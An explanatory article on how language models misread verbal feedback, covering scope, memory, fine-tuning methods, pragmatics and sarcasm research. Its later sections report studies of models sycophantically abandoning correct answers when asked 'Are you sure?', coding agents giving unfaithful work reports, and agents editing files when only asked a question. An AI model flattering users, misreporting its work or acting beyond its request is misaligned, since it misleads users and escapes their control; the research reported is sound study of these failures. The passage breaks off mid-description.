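# How language models overgeneralize and misread verbal feedback

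## What is verbal feedback, and how can a model misread it?

Verbal feedback is a remark in ordinary language about what a language model did or should do. A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. "Too long" is verbal feedback, and so is "this code crashes when the list is empty". People give such feedback all the time, usually without thinking of it as feedback, because they would correct a colleague the same way. Models often understand these remarks and give a better second answer, but sometimes they apply a correction meant for one kind of task to another, or obey a sarcastic aside as if it were an order.

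*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) opens with a useful running example: "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." This feedback takes a few seconds to write and specifies both the task and the recipient.

The main alternative to a remark like this is a scalar label, which reduces feedback to a number or a choice, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a vote for one of two answers. Reinforcement learning methods, which train a system by rewarding good results, have traditionally needed a number, so developers often convert remarks into one and lose much of the detail. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two critiques, one calling an answer redundant but correct and the other calling it compact but full of typos, which might both become a reward of 0.8. Similarly, a thumbs-down on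 an email draft doesn't show whether the problem was the emojis, the length or the greeting.

Verbal feedback carries more information than a rating, but someone or something has to interpret it. Luo and colleagues point out that users' remarks often mix praise with complaint, carry emotion, or express doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe try again?"), and that it is unclear how to turn such remarks into a score. It can be just as unclear how a model should respond to them. The tone of a thumbs-down is harder to misread, though people press that button for many reasons too.

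### Where feedback takes effect

The same feedback can have very different effects depending on whether it stays in the current conversation, is saved in memory, or changes the model's weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts methods by when the feedback acts. Feedback that a model uses while answering affects only that episode unless it is saved in memory, whereas feedback used in training affects every later interaction.

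In the current conversation, the remark stays in the context, the text the model processes when it answers, so it can affect every later answer. The effect lasts until the user reverses it with another sentence ("emojis are fine in this one") or starts a new chat. A user who wants the remark to last can paste it into every new prompt, but Stephan and colleagues note that long prompts make each answer more expensive and that, as remarks accumulate, it gets harder to work out which ones apply to the task.

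A memory automates the pasting. The assistant's software writes down a statement about what the user likes, called a stored preference, and shows it to the model in later conversations. The model does not change, and the stored preference lasts until someone edits or deletes it.

Deleting a saved memory can take more work than users might expect. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often without removing its source. To remove the fact fully, users have to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any copies in files or connected apps. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude's memory entries also remain after the chats they came from are gone, though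 users can read the entries by topic, correct them, or reset the whole memory.

Some stored preferences apply only to certain answers. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for relevant context when doing so is likely to improve a response. This kind of step is a gate, which determines whether a piece of feedback applies to the current prompt before the feedback can affect the answer.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns a prompt into text. A lesson in the weights applies in every conversation with that version of the model, without a reminder in the context. It is also the hardest kind to remove. Models do not store text like a database, as Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* puts it, so there is no entry to find and delete. A user can withdraw permission for future training, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model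 improvement privacy settings?* says that the user's data will remain part of models already trained and of training already under way. Developers can return to an earlier copy of the weights and lose whatever else the model has learned since, or they can train again in the hope of reversing the behaviour.

### How a remark gets into the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with an answer, so a person or a program first has to turn feedback like "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" into examples. Much of what the model learns about when the feedback applies depends on those examples.

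One possible translation is a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. For the emoji remark, the prompt might ask for an email to the boss, and the pair would be a draft with emojis and the same draft without them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on such pairs directly, where earlier methods first trained a separate model to score answers. The method raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It changes the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order, and it penalizes drift from the model's starting point.

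Another method, context distillation, trains a model to behave without an instruction as it does when the instruction is in its prompt. In the version that *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes, the same model is both teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt includes the instruction, and training moves the student's predictions closer to the teacher's. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to make permanent what a model would otherwise lose whenever its context resets.

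However, distillation makes the teacher's behaviour permanent, and that behaviour may not be what the user meant. If a model with the emoji remark in its prompt strips emojis from everything, distillation trains it to keep doing so. Preference pairs that a model generates for itself have the same weakness. Stephan and colleagues say that their own pairs capture the change a user wants only to the extent that the model interprets the feedback correctly.

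A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights used alongside a model's original ones. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W₀ + BA, and training changes only B and A. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the storage needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

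Adapters are attractive for feedback because the change stays separable from the original model. Subtracting the product BA recovers that model, and adding a different product installs a different lesson. Feedback stored in its own adapter is therefore about as easy to remove as a stored preference. But while the adapter is switched on, it is used in answering every prompt, including prompts that have nothing to do with the feedback.

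### Applying a remark in the wrong place

The scope of a piece of feedback is the set of situations in which the person who gave it wants it applied. For the emoji remark, that is emails to the user's boss. Stephan and colleagues sort prompts by how they stand to the scope, and for this remark the groups might look as follows:

- In-scope prompts, where the feedback should apply: "Draft an email to my boss asking for Friday off."
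- Near-scope prompts, which resemble those but where it should not apply: "Draft an email to my sister about Friday's party."
- Out-of-scope prompts, which are unrelated: "Explain how vaccines work."

Overgeneralization is applying feedback outside its scope, as when the model leaves emojis out of the email to the sister. Undergeneralization is failing to apply feedback everywhere within its scope, as when the model removes the emojis from the email about Friday but a week later puts one in an apology to the same boss.

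Near-scope prompts are the most revealing of these. A model that applied the feedback to every email, not just those to the boss, would respond correctly to the prompts about Friday off and vaccines and go wrong only on the one about the sister. Tests also need to check for both failures at once, because a model can easily avoid overgeneralizing by ignoring all feedback, or avoid undergeneralizing on this remark by never using emojis.

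The emoji remark is unusually helpful because its scope is explicit. A user who says only "too long" may want shorter work emails but longer personal ones.

### Mistaking what a remark is doing

People also use sentences to complain, joke, ask, quote and vent. A model misreads the act when it mistakes the purpose of a remark, for example by taking a complaint, a joke or a question for an instruction.

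The emoji remark is normally an instruction. But a user might paste it into a chat as the funniest entry in a list of rules that a colleague wrote for his own assistant, and add, "can you believe he needed to spell this out?" The user is sharing something funny, so a model that replies by promising to leave out emojis has misread the remark. A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat an instruction as if the user only wanted sympathy. For example, a user who sees three rocket emojis in a draft might type the remark in irritation, wanting them removed, and the model might apologize and agree that emojis can seem unprofessional but leave the draft unchanged.

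Mistaking the scope of feedback and misreading what kind of act it was can produce the same behavior. If a model drops emojis from an email for no good reason, it may have stretched a real instruction too far, or it may have treated a joke as an instruction. The remedies differ. Stating more clearly when the rule applies would help with the stretched instruction but not with the joke, which the model should not have turned into a rule at all.

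### The emoji remark in each place

Both errors are easy to fix within the conversation. Suppose the user asks for the email to her boss, makes the remark, then asks for a birthday message to a friend, and the message has no emojis. She notices at once, probably knows why, and fixes it with one more line. If the model instead answers her remark with an apology and no new draft, she can fix that by repeating herself.

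When a remark is stored in memory, its scope can go wrong at two points. The software may lose the scope when writing the remark down, so that "no emojis in emails to my boss" becomes "user dislikes emojis". Or the software may record the remark accurately, and the model may still apply it to the birthday message. Researchers who study personal assistants call the overgeneralization of stored preferences over-personalization. A misread act causes an error when the memory is written, as when the colleague's rule, pasted in for a laugh, is stored as a fact about the user. Either kind of error may surface weeks later in an unrelated task, when she no longer remembers the conversation and has little reason to suspect it.

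An error trained into a model's weights can affect people other than the user who gave the feedback. If a developer trains the emoji remark into a model that many customers share, and the lesson spreads beyond emails to bosses, then people who never objected to emojis get fewer of them and cannot trace the change to a stranger's remark. A misread act does similar harm when, for example, a training program counts sarcastic praise as approval and rewards the answer that annoyed the user. Stephan and colleagues designed a method called C3PO to train a remark into the weights without the lesson spreading to situations where it doesn't apply.

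### Why the errors matter more now

Assistants increasingly keep what people tell them. Anthropic turns Claude's memory on by default for individual accounts, both free and paid. Ordinary chat shares this memory with Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing Claude whole tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. In Anthropic's own example, which is similar to the emoji remark, a user asks Cowork to draft an update for a manager, and the memory already includes who the manager is and how they like updates written. This is convenient if the stored preference is right, but a wrong one goes into work that the user may not be checking line by line.

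Developers are also training on ordinary use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding tool Cursor turns users' responses to its model Composer into reward signals, and can release an updated version as often as every five hours. They track, among other measures, how often users send dissatisfied follow-ups, which requires some way to distinguish dissatisfaction from everything else people type. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the relevant setting is on.

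Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, drop the separate scoring step. Their method shows the model the user's next message, checks which parts of the original answer the model now assigns a lower probability, and trains it away from those parts. They acknowledge that the meaning of such messages depends on the surrounding conversation. Since no annotator interprets the message before the update, the model's interpretation determines what it learns.

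## Why does a remark not settle where it applies?

Unlike the emoji remark, most feedback doesn't state its scope. Someone who types "Too long" under an answer has told the assistant only that this answer should have been shorter. A good assistant would probably consider shortening the next one too, but whether it should depends on things the user didn't type.

### What speakers leave out

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how people routinely fill such gaps in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate by giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more, saying only what they believe and have evidence for, staying relevant, and being clear. A listener who assumes this can work out what a speaker meant beyond the literal words. In Grice's example, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by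 answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has literally said only that the garage exists, but his answer would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut, so the driver concludes that it is probably open.

Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature, which the speaker can withdraw without contradicting himself. In the version of the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), the helper can do so by adding that he doesn't know whether the station is open. A user can do the same by saying, "Too long, but only because I'm on my phone."

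On this account, leaving out the scope is usually considerate. If a user thinks it is obvious that she means quick factual questions, saying so would waste words. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation about requests to personal assistants and uses it to build a method for handling stored preferences.

To work out what a remark leaves unsaid, a listener needs several things. Grice's list includes the conventional meaning of the words, the context, other background knowledge, and the fact that both people have all of this and know that they both have it. That last item is less reliable between a user and an assistant. If the user is reading on her phone between meetings, a colleague across the desk can see that, but the assistant can't, and she may not think to mention it.

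Even with perfect background knowledge, there may be no single right answer about where a remark applies. Grice noted that several explanations can each make sense of the same remark, and that the list may be open-ended, in which case what the speaker implied is indeterminate. The user who typed "Too long" might mean this answer, all answers to factual questions, or anything she reads on her phone. She may also not have thought about it. Grice compared information to money, which people often give without knowing how the recipient will use it.

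### General statements have exceptions

Sometimes users do generalize, as in "I like short answers" or "bullet points are annoying", but they rarely say whether they mean all answers, most or some. Linguists call such a statement a generic when it is about a kind of thing ("tigers are striped") and a habitual when it is about what someone regularly does ("John runs"). Stored preferences such as "user dislikes emojis" are often generics or habituals too.

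A generic statement such as "ducks lay eggs" can be true despite exceptions, in this case drakes. But people often also accept the corresponding claim about every member of the kind. In *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) asked 56 people online to judge both sorts of statement. For properties that belong to only one sex, participants accepted the generic 85% of the time and the false version with "all" 51% of the time. Some may have read "all ducks" charitably, as all kinds of duck or all female ducks. When the experimenters first told a new group how many ducks there are in the world, to make them think of individual birds, acceptance of the "all" version fell to 30%. Acceptance also depended on the property. Participants accepted "all" statements only 13% of the time when the property was common but not part of what the thing is, as in "all cars have radios".

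Participants in this experiment saw the word "all" and treated it as if it weren't there. The reverse matters most for feedback, where an assistant may read a sentence without "all" as if it included the word. Other studies tested this reverse case, and *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as finding that undergraduates take generics to cover almost all members of a kind.

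How can one form of sentence cover nearly all tigers, half of all ducks and the tiny share of mosquitoes that carry malaria? Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, propose that a generic has a simple but vague meaning. It is true if the property's prevalence p, the chance that the next member of the kind will have it, is above some threshold θ, and the sentence leaves θ open. The listener considers every possible threshold and combines them with what she already believed about prevalence:

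L(p, θ | generic) ∝ P(θ) · P(p) if p > θ, and 0 otherwise.

(The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The listener rescales the results so that they add up to 1.) If she knows nothing about the property, every prevalence and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely to her. A prevalence of 0.8 is compatible with four times as many thresholds as a prevalence of 0.2, so it gets four times the weight. When she hears the generic, her expected prevalence rises from one half to two thirds. She takes the generic to mean "a lot", but remains quite unsure how much.

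A listener who does know something about the subject relies mostly on that knowledge. She knows that in most kinds of animal either no member lays eggs or about half do, so from "robins lay eggs" she concludes that about half of robins do. Sentences about habits work the same way. "Mary climbs mountains" may be true if Mary makes a few climbs a year, but "John runs" would be an odd thing to say of a man who went running three times last year. Such sentences depend on expectations about future cases. In an example Tessler and Goodman discuss, a clerk can be said to handle the mail from Antarctica although none has ever arrived. By the same reasoning, "I like short answers" is partly a claim about requests that the user has not yet made, and how many of them it covers depends on what the listener knows about people who say such things.

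Language models seem to read generics broadly. Peters and colleagues showed 18 research conclusions to laypeople, to scientists, and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, neither of which is still current. They asked how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. For conclusions in generic form, ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points above laypeople's and DeepSeek's were 0.53 above. Psychologists and biomedical researchers, who knew the fields in question, read these conclusions most narrowly, with ratings 0.32 and 0.48 points below laypeople's.

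Models are nonetheless sensitive to how generics work. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) had twelve models judge whether generics were acceptable. The models weighed how common a property is against how well it distinguishes the kind, much as people do, though less clearly. But judging whether a generic is acceptable is a different task from deciding which cases it covers, and the paper cites earlier work in which models treated generics as universal claims and struggled with exceptions. All of this evidence concerns statements of fact, so it applies fairly directly to a stored preference like "user dislikes emojis" but only by analogy to an instruction like "no emojis".

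### Instructions and descriptions

A description of what someone values applies to more new cases than an instruction about one case does. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies this difference with a game about picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's worth is the sum of the values of its features, such as its colour and whether it has spots. A guide who knows these values can give a tourist an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("blue is worth −2"). A tourist who takes words literally follows the instruction if that mushroom is in front of him and otherwise picks at random, but the description helps him with every blue mushroom he meets.

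Which kind of advice is better depends on the horizon H, the number of choices that the tourist will make using it. The value of a piece of advice u to a helpful guide is

U(u) = (1/H) · U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u),

where U_present is the reward that the tourist can expect in the patch he is looking at and U_future is the reward he can expect in a typical later patch. With H = 1 only the present patch counts, and instructions do best. With H = 4, later patches have three quarters of the weight, and descriptions do better.

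Sumers and colleagues then had 99 people play the guide, each advising 28 tourists whose itineraries they could see. Of these guides, 96 used both kinds of advice, and as a group they preferred instructions for tourists with a single patch to visit and descriptions for the rest. The form of the advice was therefore evidence of how widely the guide meant it to apply. A simulated tourist that used this evidence, by inferring the guide's horizon and values together, earned an average of 0.94 in later patches. One that took the advice literally earned 0.79, one that assumed a short horizon earned 0.83, and one that assumed a long horizon earned 0.91. The tourist that inferred the horizon did slightly better than one that knew the true horizon (0.93), because the human guides didn't follow the theory exactly.

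In a chat, "cut the second paragraph" is like the instruction, and it doesn't apply to an answer with one paragraph. "I read these on my phone" is like the description, and it should affect many later answers. "Too long" is a bit of both: it describes one answer, works as a request to shorten it, and hints at what the user values. Participants in the game also chose their advice from menus with fixed meanings, so in ordinary conversation the form of a remark is probably a weaker clue to where it applies.

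### The Rational Speech Acts model

Sumers and colleagues built their inferring tourist on the Rational Speech Acts model, or RSA, which turns Grice's reasoning into arithmetic. The listener asks who would have said this, and why they would have chosen these words over others. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, set it out with three formulas, in which u is what the speaker says and w is what she might mean:

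- A literal listener rules out the meanings that would make the words false and otherwise keeps his earlier beliefs: P_lit(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise.
- A speaker prefers words that would lead this literal listener to her meaning: P_S(u | w) ∝ exp(α · U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = log P_lit(w | u) and α is how consistently she picks the best option. A common extension subtracts a cost for words that take more effort.
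- The actual listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice: P_L(w | u) ∝ P_S(u | w) · P(w).

Their example has three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only, and one with neither. The speaker can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat", and she says "glasses". Two faces fit, so the literal listener gives each of them a probability of one half. But if her friend had both, "hat" would have identified him. With α = 1, a speaker with that friend says "hat" two thirds of the time and "glasses" one third of the time, while a speaker whose friend has only glasses always says "glasses". If all three faces were equally likely beforehand, the listener is now 75% sure that the friend is the one with glasses only. When people placed bets in experiments with games like this, RSA predicted the bets closely.

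Goodman and Frank acknowledge a large body of evidence that real speakers are egocentric and make mistakes, and that they choose their words under time pressure. They present RSA as a model of what listeners assume, perhaps optimistically, about speakers. If the assumption is wrong about a particular speaker, so is the listener's conclusion. RSA also doesn't describe what happens inside a language model, which learns to handle implied meaning from text, without these formulas. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) cites some studies finding that pragmatic abilities emerge in language models and others finding large gaps. RSA is more useful here as a standard, because it makes explicit what a careful listener would have to know.

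### "Too long", worked through

When a user asks a factual question, gets a long answer and writes "Too long", she might mean that this answer was too long, that answers to factual questions should be shorter, or that all answers should be. Her words are true in all three cases, so a literal listener can't tell from them how widely the remark applies.

For each possible meaning, a pragmatic listener needs to know the prior, which is how likely that meaning was before the user chose her words, and the chance that a user who meant it would write just "Too long". This second chance is highest for the narrowest meaning, because a user who cares only about this answer has no reason to add anything, while one who wants every answer shorter has some reason to write "keep your answers short". The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

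| What she means | Prior | Chance of writing just "Too long" | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This answer only | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.58 |
| All factual questions | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.34 |
| All answers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.52, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior, the probability of each meaning after the remark. (The posteriors add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.)

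Suppose she now asks another factual question. The second and third meanings both cover it, so the probability that the feedback applies is 0.42. If she asks for a report instead, only the third meaning covers it, and the probability is 0.09. Before the listener took her choice of words into account, these probabilities were 0.50 and 0.15. They fell because a user with a broad complaint would more often have said it was broad, so a short remark is slight evidence against a broad reading.

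### When to apply it

A probability of 0.42 doesn't yet tell the assistant what to do. That also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Call the cost of wrongly applying the feedback c_apply and the cost of wrongly ignoring it c_ignore, and let p be the probability that the feedback is in scope. Applying it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · c_apply. Ignoring it is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p · c_ignore. Applying is the better bet when

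(1 − p) · c_apply < p · c_ignore,

and solving for p gives the rule: apply the feedback when

p > c_apply / (c_apply + c_ignore).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Since 0.42 is below that, the assistant should answer the next factual question at its usual length. It should also write the report at full length.

If wrongly ignoring the feedback is twice as bad as wrongly applying it, perhaps because the user gets annoyed at repeating herself, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33. The assistant should now shorten the factual answer but still not the report. Shortening the report would be justified only if wrongly ignoring the feedback were more than ten times as bad as wrongly applying it. So the same two words, with the same probabilities, can justify different behaviour on the next question depending on how bad each mistake would be.

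In the case of the emoji remark, one mistake is worse than the other. An emoji in a message to the boss may embarrass the user, while a message to her sister without one is only a bit flat. If an assistant can't tell whether an email is going to her boss, it should leave emojis out, even when it thinks the boss is a fairly unlikely recipient.

The assistant could also ask a question such as "Should I keep answers like this short from now on?" This is worthwhile if it inconveniences the user less than the better of the two guesses would on average. If both mistakes are equally inconvenient and p = 0.42, the better guess is to ignore the feedback, with an expected inconvenience of 0.42 times that of a mistake. A short question might well inconvenience the user less than that the first time, but probably not if the assistant asks after every remark.

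### One person's priors and costs

The formulas combine priors and costs but don't supply their values for a particular person. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) notes in its account of RSA that a listener whose prior strongly favours one meaning can resolve a message that leaves another listener uncertain. Suppose this user has already shortened several factual answers by hand, and the priors for her are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 instead. With the same chances of writing "Too long", the probability that the remark covers her next factual question rises from 0.42 to 0.74, and the assistant should shorten the answer even if both mistakes are equally costly. A colleague would have learned such priors over months of working with her, but an assistant starts a new chat without them unless a memory supplies them.

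Averages over many users can help at the start. By one estimate, about half of users' corrections hold for everyone. But an average can't show which half a given remark belongs to, and it is even less help in telling whether this user wants short answers to her tax questions.

It is even harder to learn how much each mistake harms the user, because she is more likely to notice one than the other. If an assistant wrongly ignores "Too long", she sees another long answer and can complain again. If it wrongly applies the remark, she gets a short answer that may lack a caveat she needed, and she may never find out. An assistant that estimates these harms from complaints alone will therefore tend to set c_apply too low, which also makes its threshold for applying her feedback too low.

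## How do models mistake sarcasm, venting and questions for instructions?

The arithmetic for "Too long" rests on the assumption that the user is complaining about an answer. She usually is, but she might instead be answering the assistant's question about a film or quoting an editor's comment on her novel. An assistant has to work out how she is using the words before it can decide where they apply.

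### Speech acts

A speech act is what a person does by saying something, such as promising, warning, complaining or asking. The philosopher J. L. Austin made the idea well known in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). People can use the same words to perform different acts. "The window is open" might be a report, a request to close it, or a reproach to whoever opened it.

John Searle, who developed Austin's idea, sorted speech acts partly by whether the words have to fit the world or the world has to fit the words. An assertion such as "this summary is three pages long" is true if it fits the facts. A directive such as "cut it to one page" succeeds if the listener makes the summary fit the words. An expressive such as "I'm so tired of this" conveys a feeling, and neither kind of fit applies. Searle counted questions as directives, but a question directs the listener only to answer.

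People don't always phrase a sentence in the grammatical form that matches what they mean, so a model can't go by form alone. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but nearly everyone hears a request. Searle called this an indirect speech act, and such acts are common in feedback. "Could you label the axes?" almost always means that the user wants labels, so a model that took every question literally would also fail its users.

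### Sarcasm taken as praise

Suppose a user asks for a two-line summary of a meeting and gets a full page. She writes, "Perfect, just what I needed, another essay." The assistant thanks her and offers to summarize next week's meeting the same way. If it also saves a preference for detailed summaries, she will get another full page next week.

Early chatbots missed a lot of sarcasm. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) describes a study of Reddit comments, where people often mark sarcasm with the tag "/s", which lets researchers check whether a judgment is correct. Human judges were right 83% of the time, while the model then behind ChatGPT, without special training, was right about 70% of the time.

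Later models do much better when they have the whole story. *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection* (Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy, 2025) used 56 short stories, each in two versions that ended with the same remark. The events made the remark sincere in one version and sarcastic in the other. Sometimes the versions differed by a single word, such as "slowly" instead of "quickly". On the sarcasm questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 93.3%, people 91.5% and the older GPT-4 84.8%. The human group was small and included no native speakers, so these scores don't show that o3 is better than people at detecting sarcasm.

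Real remarks rarely include all the context needed to interpret them. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that models with near-perfect accuracy on machine-written sarcasm did no better than random guessing on real human speech. They argue that the models had learned to detect statistical traces of generated text. *The Register Gap*, a 2026 paper on Nigerian public discourse, cites work in which adding retrieved background information to prompts improved sarcasm detection by up to 9.87% on a standard accuracy measure. It also notes that in Nigeria a switch from Standard English into Pidgin can itself mark sarcasm, a cue that English-only tests don't cover.

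Models can also make the opposite mistake and take sincere praise for sarcasm. Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, gave ten short stories, each in 14 versions, to 300 Chinese-speaking adults and ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one story, two singers finish an opera and one tells the other, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." People correctly judged whether such remarks were ironic 74.6% of the time, compared with 68.9% for models. But the models were better than people at identifying what the speaker believed (96.7% against 90.0%).

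The models mostly erred by inferring irony too readily. In a version where one singer did well and the other went noticeably off-key in a solo, the models' average irony rating was already above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. People's ratings rose gradually as the performance got worse and reached only 0.85 when part of the audience booed and walked out.

To separate skill from readiness, Guo and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. If H is the share of ironic remarks that a judge calls ironic, and F is the share of other remarks that the judge calls ironic, then

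d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2,

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling the two apart, and a negative c means the judge leans towards "ironic". People had d′ = 1.42 and c = −0.41, which implies that they heard irony in about 38% of the remarks that weren't ironic. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a better d′ of 2.07. But the models' values of c lay between −1.33 and −1.65, which implies that Gemini heard irony in somewhere between 62% and 73% of those remarks.

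A model with this bias might read "nice work" on a mediocre draft as sarcasm and rewrite something the user was happy with. But asking a model to rate irony may itself lead it to look for irony, and ordinary chats don't include that request. These tests with stories and Reddit comments also concern remarks about other people and events. The evidence on sarcasm aimed at a model's own answer is mostly anecdotal.

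### Venting taken as a standing rule

A user whose table has lost its borders for the second time types, "You always ruin this." She is cross and wants the borders back. An assistant with a memory might restore them but also save the rule "never change the user's formatting". A month later, when she asks it to tidy some jumbled notes, it would correct the spelling but leave the notes jumbled.

Users are often frustrated when something has gone wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined conversations in which users challenged a coding agent's report of its work. A coding agent is a model that edits and runs code on its own. These users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of 849 messages, compared with 18% in a comparison sample. Without the first challenges, the figure was still 31%. Fewer than 1% of the messages were abusive.

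Some of the dissatisfied messages contained information the agent needed. One user wrote that they had rerun the build, tried it with a new checkpoint, and found it "broken still". An agent that dismissed this as venting would have missed a test result. A model therefore has to separate the user's annoyance from what the user is reporting, and both from any rule the user is setting.

Some frustration also doesn't show in text at all. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) describes a call in which a patient answered "No." to an automated agent's question about pain, and "No." again eighteen turns later as the agent began reciting a summary. People listening to the call labelled only the second "No." as frustrated. In another call, a patient said eight weeks didn't feel like a long time to wait. Two leading models recognized the frustration from the audio, but neither did from the transcript. A typed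 "fine" may be just as ambiguous, and the model has no audio to check.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an assistant writes a rule. They gave five Claude models messages from upset users and a tool for saving notes. In some messages, the user described a setback, such as a failed exam, after feedback that left errors uncorrected, and was frustrated at having been reassured instead. In others, the user had lost a job or a pet, asked for kindness rather than advice, and mentioned a hobby where criticism hurt.

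About 92% of the notes on the frustrated users contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, as did about 48% of the notes on the grieving ones. The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions, where the models judged unrelated work. Without notes, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With notes on the frustrated users, four of the five models did so for 46% to 65%. Notes on the grieving users instead made every model 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the weaker of two.

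Besides venting, these users asked for kindness or made it fairly clear that they wanted stricter feedback, so it was reasonable to remember something. But the models wrongly turned what someone needed after a bad week into a standard for judging poems and proofs. *The Memory Trap* doesn't test exaggeration, which is a separate problem. People often say "always" loosely, just as they accept "all ducks lay eggs" though only females do, but the evidence on how often models turn such an "always" into a rule is still anecdotal.

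### "Are you sure?"

A user preparing a slide for a room of historians asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the assistant correctly answers 1869. She wants to be certain before she presents, so she asks, "Are you sure?" The assistant apologizes and changes its answer to 1859, the year digging began. It treated her question about its confidence as a correction.

Two 2023 studies measured this in models that are now long out of date. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues had ten models do seven classification tasks and then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17%. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues reported that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions after a similar challenge.

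*SWE-Touch* (2026) offers related evidence from coding agents running 2026 models, although the challenge is an edit rather than a question. While an agent is working on a task, a user changes the code in a way that conflicts with the task. MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro revised or removed the user's edit in only 15% to 18% of cases. When these three models failed tasks they had previously solved, keeping the conflicting edit was the main reason in over 70% of the failures the researchers examined.

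Claude Opus 4.8 deferred much less, with only 17% of its failures coming from keeping the edit and 38% from replacing it with a wrong fix. Across nine models, those that challenged the edit more often tended to lose less performance. Still, deferring to an edit is easier to defend than deferring to "Are you sure?", because someone who edits the code has expressed a much firmer view. Some recent agents give way easily and others don't, but we can't tell from these results how often either kind would abandon 1869.

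Questions are hard to interpret because many of them are corrections. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) analysed one project in which a person guided coding agents as they sped up software for graphics chips. Twelve of the person's 19 corrections were phrased as questions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, counts a question as a correction if it expresses doubt about a choice the agent made or points out a case that the agent's answer doesn't cover. A request for information or an explanation doesn't count as pushback. Labellers have to consider what the agent had just done, not just the user's tone.

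"Are you sure?" falls between these categories, because the user expresses some doubt without saying what it is about. A good response is to check and report the result, whether or not the answer changes. *Ask, Don't Equip* illustrates why checking is useful. Each large improvement in the project followed a question that rejected a claimed limit or moved the agent to a different part of the problem. The questions supplied no new information, but they prompted measurements that the agent could have made earlier but had no reason to.

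### Questions answered with edits

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) measure how often agents respond to questions by changing files. In one case, a user asked a coding agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, how feasible a change would be. The agent replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already made the change.

For the test, Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, *SWE-chat* (2026), cut each one partway through, and had another model continue it as the user for at most three exchanges. The simulated user asked only questions, such as how to deploy the program or why part of it was slow, and never asked for a change. The agent's instructions were to make the smallest change that would accomplish the user's request. A judge model then checked whether the agent had edited, created or deleted any files.

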